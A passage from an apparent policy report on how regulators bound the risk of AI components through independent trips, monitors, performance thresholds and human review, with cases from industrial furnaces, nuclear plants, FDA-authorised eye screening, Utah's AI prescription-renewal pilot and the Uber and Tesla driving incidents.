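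- It acts early enough. TR 5469 points out that inertia can carry a system into a dangerous state after the back-up has taken over, and a furnace holds a lot of heat.
- The network cannot change the trip's settings, and the two share no sensor, valve or power supply whose failure would disable the trip just when the network goes wrong.
- It fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands. Engineers can use the existing standards for this, and they can send the trip false high readings without heating anything.

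The owner also has to know how often the trip will be needed with the network in control. If the old controller needed it once in ten years, a trip that fails once in 1,000 demands would fail to stop an overheating about once in 10,000 years, which meets the target. If the network needs it once a month, the same trip will fail to stop an overheating about once in 83 years, which is 120 times too often. This can happen even when the trip works as designed and is completely separate from the network.

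TR 5469 gives an AI that changes the demand on a safety system as its example of level C. It also says that redesigning a system so that the AI no longer influences the risk converts the use to level C. So a class III network may still be in a part of the table with no adequate methods, even if it has a good trip separate from it. To reach level D, the owner has to limit the network's behaviour as well as separate it from the trip.

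The owner can do this without trusting the network by limiting how many trips it can cause. If the owner permanently returns to the old controller after the network has caused two trips, the network can add at most two demands over the furnace's life, however badly it performs. With a trip system that fails once in 1,000 demands, these add about a 1 in 500 chance of an accident. The owner could also use a limiter that keeps the fuel flow within a range in which the furnace cannot overheat, if such a range exists.

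### What the trip cannot guarantee

A trip does not ensure that the network runs the furnace well. The network could keep the steel too cool to harden and never trigger the trip. It could also trigger the trip twice a week and ruin a batch each time, without putting anyone in danger. The owner therefore still needs a suitability threshold that covers useful output and needless stops. This threshold is far easier to test than one for safety, because an ordinary trial of a few months would show most of the problems, and mistakes would lose money without endangering lives.

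Tighter limits make the furnace safer only up to a point, after which they remove the reason for having the network. A thermostat could probably replace a network confined to a few degrees on either side of a fixed temperature. TR 5469 notes that simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that it behaves like the limiter itself. More advanced methods from control theory calculate a region that the system is guaranteed not to leave, but TR 5469 describes these regions as typically conservative.

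Even so, TR 5469 favors architectures that can tolerate a failure over those that rely only on improving the AI. It describes three: a non-AI back-up, a supervisor that enforces limits, and several AI models that vote. Voting is the weakest choice for this furnace because a single cause could make several models fail together. TR 5469 recommends reducing this risk of common-cause failure by using separate teams, training data and sensors.

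### The objection from German safety experts

In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by Germany's occupational safety commission (KAN), André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety criticised TR 5469 while it was still a draft. They objected that the usage levels take no account of the actual risk from the whole system and its application, and that the technology classes depend only on compliance with standards. Since those standards did not address AI, the classes said little about the technology itself, such as how hard a deep learning system is to describe in full.

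The objection about risk is partly right. A network that stops a conveyor belt before it pinches a finger and one that shuts down a chemical reactor would both be at level A1. If both were also class III, the table would give the same result for each, even though the conveyor belt needs much less reliability. For class II, the published version does account for risk, because engineers derive the extra requirements from the risk-reduction methods in existing standards. TR 5469 also states that the required level of functional safety does not depend on whether a system uses AI. The furnace's owner therefore has to work out from the hazard, not the table, how reliable the protection must be, and then use the table to find out whether there is a known way to show that an AI component can provide it.

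The objection about classes is harder to answer. Two companies could put the same network in different classes if one had more confidence in its extra tests, and the definitions would not settle which class was correct. Steimers and Bömer thought another part of the draft, which discusses properties such as transparency and the complexity of the environment, would be a better basis for judging the technology.

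ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which may give engineers firmer rules. It will have several parts. The part on requirements is meant for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. It will cover AI inside a safety function, AI as a development tool, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, such as the trip on the furnace. The specification was still in draft in April 2026, when national bodies finished commenting on the part that contains examples, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

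### What nuclear regulators accept

Operators of nuclear plants face the same choice with more at stake. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC). It states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. The paper shows how the three regulators were thinking about the problem, but it is neither a set of requirements nor official guidance.

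Their main suggestion is to get reliability from the system's architecture. They write that in many applications, an operator could combine AI with the simplest possible technology to prevent unknown failures from causing harm. Conventional components that limit what the AI can output may eliminate the consequences of an unexpected failure. Otherwise, the operator should consider whether the consequences are tolerable, or whether another independent system "of sufficient reliability" can manage them.

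The regulators sort uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. The hardest cases are those where a failure would be serious and nobody would have enough time to check the output. In these cases, either the AI has to work properly or more robust components have to deal with its failure. The regulators also recognise that conventional technology may be unable to intervene in some applications, and that in others the consequences of failure may be so severe that an operator would find AI very hard to justify.

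They describe an AI that has no control over a reactor but still makes it less safe. The AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which cause more reactor shutdowns and place extra demand on the reactor's safety systems. The furnace example has the same problem, but here the AI only gives advice, and the link to safety is much easier to miss. An operator who claims that an AI cannot affect safety has to look for indirect effects like this.

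The benefits of using AI can also justify a remaining risk. Workers sometimes handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into a sealed box. An AI-controlled robot doing this work might damage the box, but the regulators suggest that this risk may be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. A table like the one in TR 5469 would not show this benefit, because it has no column for the danger that the AI removes.

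The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) has since completed a seven-month trial in which regulators and industry examined two uses of AI to interpret images or video. An earlier trial by ONR and the Environment Agency found that the reliability of AI systems was difficult to substantiate, and recommended introducing them in phases and comparing their benefits with those of traditional technology.

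ONR also commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report that is not ONR policy. The report concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, but that an operator can still justify using one by showing that its failures cause no hazard, that other components or people prevent the hazard, or that the AI removes a larger risk than it adds. Showing that a failure would be tolerable is not enough on its own, because British nuclear operators must also reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable.

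An operator might let an AI choose control settings within a fixed range after showing that every combination of settings in the range is safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator would pass the same test. The operator therefore has to show that the AI performs better than a conventional alternative, even though safety no longer depends on the AI's performance.

Adelard is more doubtful about devices that try to judge whether an AI's answer is correct. If a conventional program could always tell, the operator would use that program instead of the AI. A monitor can check whether a temperature is too high, but it usually can't check whether the AI has interpreted an image correctly. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on tools that detect unfamiliar inputs, and against treating a model's own confidence score as a probability.

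### How far a barrier lowers the claim

A conventional barrier lowers the reliability that an operator must claim for the AI. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report for ONR, gives the example of an AI that shuts equipment down, with a conventional system or a human operator as back-up. It lists this among the uses in which the AI needs only a "modest integrity claim". The operator must still claim some reliability, because false alarms would cause outages.

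Neither the joint paper nor Adelard's reports give a figure for the reduction. The nearest equivalent is a table in the route map that rates an AI system's risk as low, medium or high. If the AI could significantly affect safety functions, the rating is high when its failures are hard to detect and medium when conventional monitors or people can easily detect them. If the AI could have only a minor effect, the ratings are medium and low respectively. Easily detected failures therefore lower the rating by one step, but the steps are not quantified. The table also leaves out how often the AI fails, because this is so hard to estimate.

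The furnace shows how an operator could calculate the reduction for a particular plant. With no trip, the network has to keep dangerous overheatings below one in 10,000 years. With an independent trip that fails once in 1,000 demands, the network can make one dangerous error in ten years. This claim is a thousand times weaker, so the owner needs about 30 years of operation without such an error to support it, instead of 30,000. Thirty similar furnaces could provide that in a year. If one in 100 of the network's dangerous errors also disabled the trip, the reduction would be only about ninetyfold.

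The size of the reduction therefore depends almost entirely on what the owner can prove about the trip. The owner still has to meet the original target of one accident in 10,000 years, but the hardest part of the proof now concerns the trip, which is simple enough to test. Some part of the system must still meet a demanding technical standard, as advocates of capability thresholds insist, but it need not be the AI.

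Operators have little experience of applying this to AI in nuclear plants. Adelard says more research is needed on how much monitors and guards can reduce risk. It judges the British nuclear industry to be early in the first of three phases, and expects regulators to accept the first AI components only in the second phase, for uses that demand little reliability.

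## Medicine: performance tests combined with conditions of use

American medical device law also makes approval depend on whether known safeguards are enough. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need. These classes are separate from the technology classes in TR 5469, although both schemes reserve class III for products that nobody can show to be safe enough by the usual methods.

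### How device law uses controls

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* (2010), a device belongs in class I if general controls are "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance of the safety and effectiveness of the device". According to FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, general controls include registration with the agency, good manufacturing practice, injury reports and mandatory recalls. A device belongs in class II if general controls are not enough but the FDA can specify *special controls* that would provide that assurance.

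Under the FDA's definition, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, a class III device meets two conditions. There is too little information to conclude that general and special controls would be enough, and the device supports life, is substantially important in preventing harm to health, or presents a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Before selling it, the maker must prove that the particular device is safe and effective and obtain premarket approval.

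Under this law, special controls can include clinical performance tests as well as labels and operator training. The FDA can therefore set both a suitability threshold and operational controls in a single class II decision, as it did for diabetic eye screening.

### An eye test with no clinician

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects the disease. Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* describes it as the first AI diagnostic system on the American market to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018), the agency placed it in class II and created a new category for such software.

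The test takes place in an ordinary doctor's office. Staff photograph the patient's retinas and upload the images to a server. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the software returns one of two results if the images are good enough. Either it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should be tested again in a year.

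Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed a retina took the pictures after four hours of training. The researchers compared the software's results with a specialist reading centre's grades of more detailed images of the same eyes. They had set minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity in advance. The software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and could give a result for 96% of participants.

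IDx-DR passed the sensitivity test only narrowly. When the company ran an updated version on data from the same trial, sensitivity was 87.7% (95% confidence interval 82.2% to 92.0%), according to *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the FDA record published by the consultancy Innolitics. The true figure could therefore be slightly below the 85% threshold.

Some of the conditions attached to IDx-DR narrow its scope. According to Innolitics, it is approved for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. People already diagnosed need a specialist anyway, and the trial provided no evidence about them. Excluding them does not improve the software's reading of other patients' images.

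Other conditions reduce errors within that scope. The clinic has to use the Topcon NW400 camera so that its images resemble those from the trial, and its staff need training to take usable pictures. The software also withholds a result when an image is too poor, which prevents some wrong answers but leaves the patient without a diagnosis until someone takes a better picture or refers them.

A tool that misses about one case in eight may still be worth using on its own if many patients would otherwise go unexamined. An FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician said that about half of patients with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with diabetes, 200 have more than mild retinopathy. If half the group saw an eye doctor who never made a mistake, the doctor would find about 100 cases. If all 1,000 took the test during a routine visit, the software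 would find about 175 cases and send roughly 80 people without the condition to a specialist unnecessarily.

This assumes that people who skip eye appointments are as likely to be ill as those who attend. In a 2024 trial, Wolf and colleagues found evidence that on-the-spot testing reaches more people. They offered it to half of 164 young people with diabetes and referred the rest to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% in the second. However, the participants were aged 8 to 21, which is outside the system's approved scope.

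Repeating the test every year is a further control, because it gives the software another chance to find the 25 cases it missed. Repetition would help much less if the same cause, such as damage outside the camera's field of view, hid the disease every year.

Minimum scores differ between products. A rival, AEYE-DS, had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, and reached 93% and 91% in a trial of 531 people, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. Among the same 1,000 patients, a product that only just met the IDx-DR minimums would miss 30 cases and refer 140 healthy people, while one that only just met the AEYE-DS minimums would miss 36 and refer 104. Which pair of minimums is better depends on how many unnecessary referrals are worth accepting to find one more case.

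Routine use can also be harder than a trial. Around the time of the American approval, van der Heijden and colleagues tested IDx-DR in a Dutch diabetes service. Only 898 of 1,415 people had images that both the software and the experts could grade. Among those, the software detected 91% of the 22 cases that needed referral under one grading scale and 68% of the 73 under another. Both estimates are rough because there were so few cases, but they show why the FDA had reason to specify the camera and the exact level of disease. The company tested the 2022 update on the original trial's data, so that test could not add evidence about routine use.

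### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine, and the system checks this against Surescripts, a record of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment.

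State and federal laws technically do not allow AI to renew prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

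Early press reports described a much larger first phase. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so the total would be 2,250 prescriptions.

The difference affects how much the review can prove. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a harmful renewal would support a harm rate below about 1.2%, and 1,250 would support one below about 0.24%. These rates are averages over roughly 190 drugs, only five of which prevent blood clots. If patients asked for every drug equally often, physicians would see about six or seven requests for those five in the first phase. They could easily miss a serious problem with them.

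The agreement also sets no minimum results, unlike the eye trial, which had thresholds of 85% and 82.5%. The parties agreed only to measure how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. State officials have since written that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. Without a set minimum, the officials have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

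#### Which drugs, and who pays for mistakes

The drug list is the main limit on the pilot's scope. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Clinical experts had some other risky drugs removed before the launch.

Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The Office answered that many ordinary renewals happen without one. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill from their own records, and doctors covering for a colleague often approve requests with little individual review. The Office also noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude people who particularly need the service. It recommended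 that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and record why any patients decline.

This is a fair argument for comparing the AI with actual care instead of ideal care. But the Office conceded that emergency doctors can examine the patient, while Doctronic's AI cannot, and that a long medical record is most useful for chronic disease. The Office's claim that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most is even weaker. The list includes metformin and several statins, and the memorandum itself mentions kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as useful information in a full record.

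The Office proposed tighter controls for particular drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. For three drugs that prevent clots, it wanted the AI to ask about signs of bleeding (including bleeding in the brain), recent or planned invasive procedures, and newly started medicines that interact with the drug. If a patient answered yes to any of these questions, the request would go to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit after about 90 days. These rules would make the system's task easier, because it would have to recognise a warning sign and stop, without judging how serious it is.

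Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The agreement preserves the right of anyone harmed to seek a legal remedy from the company. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state has agreed not to discipline clinicians for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled.

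Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the question of accountability in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she considers the contract unclear about what happens if the AI's errors injure patients, and she warns that vendors may later change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

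#### What the first results show

TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious, and state officials described that caution as welcome in a new system.

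Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, and physicians would hold back about 65 of them. In the second phase, those 65 would reach the pharmacy before a physician looked at them. In the third phase, a random sample of 5–10% would include about three to seven of them, and nobody would review the rest unless a patient or pharmacist raised a concern. Monthly sampling can show that the system is getting worse, but it does almost nothing to protect individual patients.

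Many of those 65 renewals might have been harmless. Yesil (2026) reports in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement rose to 97% after a second review, which would leave about 22 disputed renewals. He adds that agreement between the AI and a reviewer does not prove that patients avoid harm from their drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

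The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has started an independent review.

#### The dispute with the medical board

In an April 2026 letter signed by eleven of its fourteen members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signers objected that the state had not consulted the board, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

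State officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. This addresses the board's concern about the first phase but not about the later ones, when the review that made the pilot safe would come too late or not at all. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, similarly objected in May that human review would become episodic.

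Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, and it seems to have learned from the dispute. In October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments, the first new prescriptions in the state that no clinician writes. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the software may choose from only eight creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

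This pilot begins with fewer reviewed patients than Doctronic's, even though its AI makes a harder decision. The main justification is that the drugs are low-risk, with redness, dryness and peeling the most likely side effects. A second company, August AI, will handle refills for stable adults and check for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI needs written permission from regulators before reducing human oversight, so reaching a certain number of patients will not be enough.

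### Whether clinicians catch the errors

The 91% agreement rate does not show how well the physicians caught mistakes. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends renewal in 10% of cases and physicians catch 90% of those errors. They disagree with 9% of its recommendations and miss errors in another 1%. If the AI is instead wrong in 18% of cases and physicians catch only half of the errors, they still disagree with 9% but miss errors in another 9%. Agreement is 91% in both scenarios, but patients receive nine times as many wrong renewals in the second.

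The Utah reviewers also judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about bleeding, the physician would see a history that did not mention it and might reasonably approve the renewal. This is a common-cause failure, and even a more careful physician would have to contact the patient or find another record to prevent it.

Experimenters can measure missed errors more directly by planting errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73% for diagnosis, compared with 85% for the others.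 If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 23 percentage points on the cases that contained them.

In another 2025 experiment, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. The experts were more accurate overall with the advice, but they also gave up some correct estimates after seeing wrong advice. The researchers put the rate of this automation bias at 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

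Both experiments were small, and neither involved prescription renewals or real patients, so 7% and 23 points are not reliable estimates of the miss rate of doctors in general for use in the harm-rate formula. The experiments do show that trained clinicians miss some errors they had the information to catch. They also show that AI can improve clinicians' average performance while leading them into particular mistakes, so a better average does not prove that review works as a safeguard.

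A hospital that relies on review should therefore measure how well reviewers catch errors on the specific task, including cases where the AI has left out a vital fact. It could also have clinicians record their own decision before they see the AI's, as NICE suggests for X-rays. This would offset some of the time the AI saves, which may be why Utah plans to reduce review instead. European law requires human oversight for high-risk AI, but that requirement doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch.

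### Software whose reasoning a clinician can check

American law also relies on clinicians through an exemption Congress created in 2016, which frees some software from device regulation if they can check its reasoning. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, to qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently rather than rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so IDx-DR would have needed authorisation even with a doctor checking every result.

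Under the exemption, a doctor's ability to see a program's reasons takes the place of a performance test by the regulator. A program that recommends a blood pressure drug, and shows the doctor the guideline and patient readings behind the recommendation, may need no FDA review before sale. A program that makes the same recommendation without showing its reasons could be regulated as a device.

The FDA's current rules are in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The agency considers how urgent a decision is and how automated the software is when deciding whether a clinician can really review the basis for the software's recommendation, according to the National Law Review. This is sensible, because an explanation is of little use to a doctor with no time to read it. But the FDA has not defined which decisions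 are time-critical, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes.

The FDA has also relaxed its requirement that exempt software offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency will no longer enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Adding inappropriate options would not help clinicians. Still, a single recommendation gives a busy clinician fewer reminders that the software might be wrong, and automation bias is a reason to test such programs before assuming that clinicians will question them.

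The exemption is weak because it depends on whether a clinician is able to check the software, and that ability protects patients only when the clinician uses it. The physicians in Pakistan had the full written cases and were free to disagree with the chatbot, but they still did worse when its advice was wrong.

Covington adds that the guidance covers only software for health professionals, not tools for patients. Doctronic's AI deals directly with patients, and from the second phase it would issue renewals before any clinician had seen them, so it seems unlikely to qualify for the exemption. Unless the FDA intervenes, the company does not have to pass a federal performance test for it. The makers of IDx-DR did have to pass one, even though their software can only refer a patient to a specialist or tell them to return in a year.

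## Automated driving: human supervision and restricted conditions

A physician reviewing a doubtful prescription renewal in Utah can take several minutes, but a driver supervising software may have two seconds to notice that the car is about to hit someone. To make up for driving software that still makes mistakes, companies mainly put a person in the driver's seat to watch and take over, and limit where and when the car may drive itself. Uber was using both controls when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

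### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One Uber employee, the operator, was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

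| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software relabels her an unknown object and treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
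| 1.5 | The software labels her an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software labels her a bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency delay begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label. Because it kept relabeling the woman, it could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although its operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians who did.

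Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash within a fixed braking limit. In this case it could not, so it did not brake hard even to soften the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

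The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which favours its product, but when a British test centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy, the car also stopped in time or slowed significantly. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

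The operator was streaming a television show. She looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Even if she had dealt perfectly with every hazard that appeared while she was looking at the road, she would still have missed about a third of hazards that came at random and needed an immediate response.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and the lack of an effective defence against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works. Other factors were the pedestrian's crossing, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's insufficient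 oversight of testing.

The finding about the operator is fair for the last six seconds before the crash, but Uber had made her almost the only protection left. Five months earlier, it had removed the second employee from each car. Its cameras could have shown supervisors that operators were using their phones, but the supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Each decision had a practical reason but made the car depend more on one person's attention.

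### Tesla's Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Uber's operator was a trained employee paid to watch the road. Tesla gives the same task to its customers. Its Autopilot system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch constantly and take over when it makes a mistake.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly on. It set many of them aside because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), in 211 of the remaining crashes the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These 211 crashes killed 14 people.

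Investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes. An attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators examined the driver's actions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention, so passing the checks did not mean that a driver was watching the road.

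These figures cover only crashes, where supervision failed. They leave out the mistakes that drivers caught, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of Autopilot's mistakes drivers missed. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla received automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States set off an airbag.

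In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It made five changes by software update:

- Drivers could choose to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, which also made it more obvious when it had switched off.
- The car demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
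- It monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on.
- It suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings.
- Warnings on some models became larger and moved closer to the driver's line of sight.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It immediately opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had the update, nine of them frontal. In a laboratory test with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told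 Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

Twenty crashes do not prove that the recall failed, because the crash rate could still have fallen. The regulator asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would help to settle this, but does not appear to have published a conclusion. By January 2026 Tesla had updated almost 99% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so a comparison now has to rely mainly on crashes before and after the update.

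Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also requires constant attention, and NHTSA is investigating it too. One inquiry concerns cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. The agency had collected 62 complaints about this by December 2025, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (2026). Another inquiry concerns nine crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions, where the software did not promptly tell drivers to take over. The agency stepped up that inquiry in March 2026, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla says an update would have prevented three of the nine. NHTSA (2026) plans to study how well the updated software detects poor visibility and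 warns the driver.

Fog is a likely source of common-cause failure in a supervised car because it can hide a stopped lorry from both the cameras and the driver. If the software doesn't detect that the cameras are obscured, the driver also gets no warning.

### Why better software can weaken supervision

A driver who is steering has to watch the road to stay in the lane, but one who is only supervising can usually look away for several seconds without consequence, so each glance at a phone makes the next one seem safer. Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this. Uber's operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

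The NTSB found evidence of automation complacency in studies of air traffic control, aircraft crashes and simulated industrial monitoring, and in the grounding of a passenger ship. It concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The research it cites also indicates that people detect failures less often when failures are rare, so more reliable software can make its supervisor less likely to notice a failure when one occurs.

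The harm-rate formula shows when this matters. The figures below are invented, and "rescue" means the driver has to step in to prevent a crash.

| Software needs a rescue once every | Driver misses | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 in 1 million miles |
| 10,000 miles | 10% | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 50% | 1 in 20,000 miles |

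If the software fails one-tenth as often and the driver stays equally alert, crashes fall by a factor of ten. If the share of failures the driver misses rises from 1% to 10%, the number of crashes stays the same as with the old software, and if it rises to 50%, there are five times as many. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need to take over from the improved software only once a year, and could plausibly miss half of its failures.

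The software can eventually become good enough that the driver's attention matters little. In this example, matching the original crash rate with nobody watching would take a hundredfold improvement, to one needed intervention per 100,000 miles. The dangerous period is before that, when the software works well enough that drivers stop watching, but drivers still sometimes have to intervene.

General research doesn't show how quickly drivers of a particular car lose attention. The manufacturer would have to measure it, perhaps by planting failures in a simulator. That method has the same drawbacks as planting errors for hospital reviewers.

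### Limiting where the car drives

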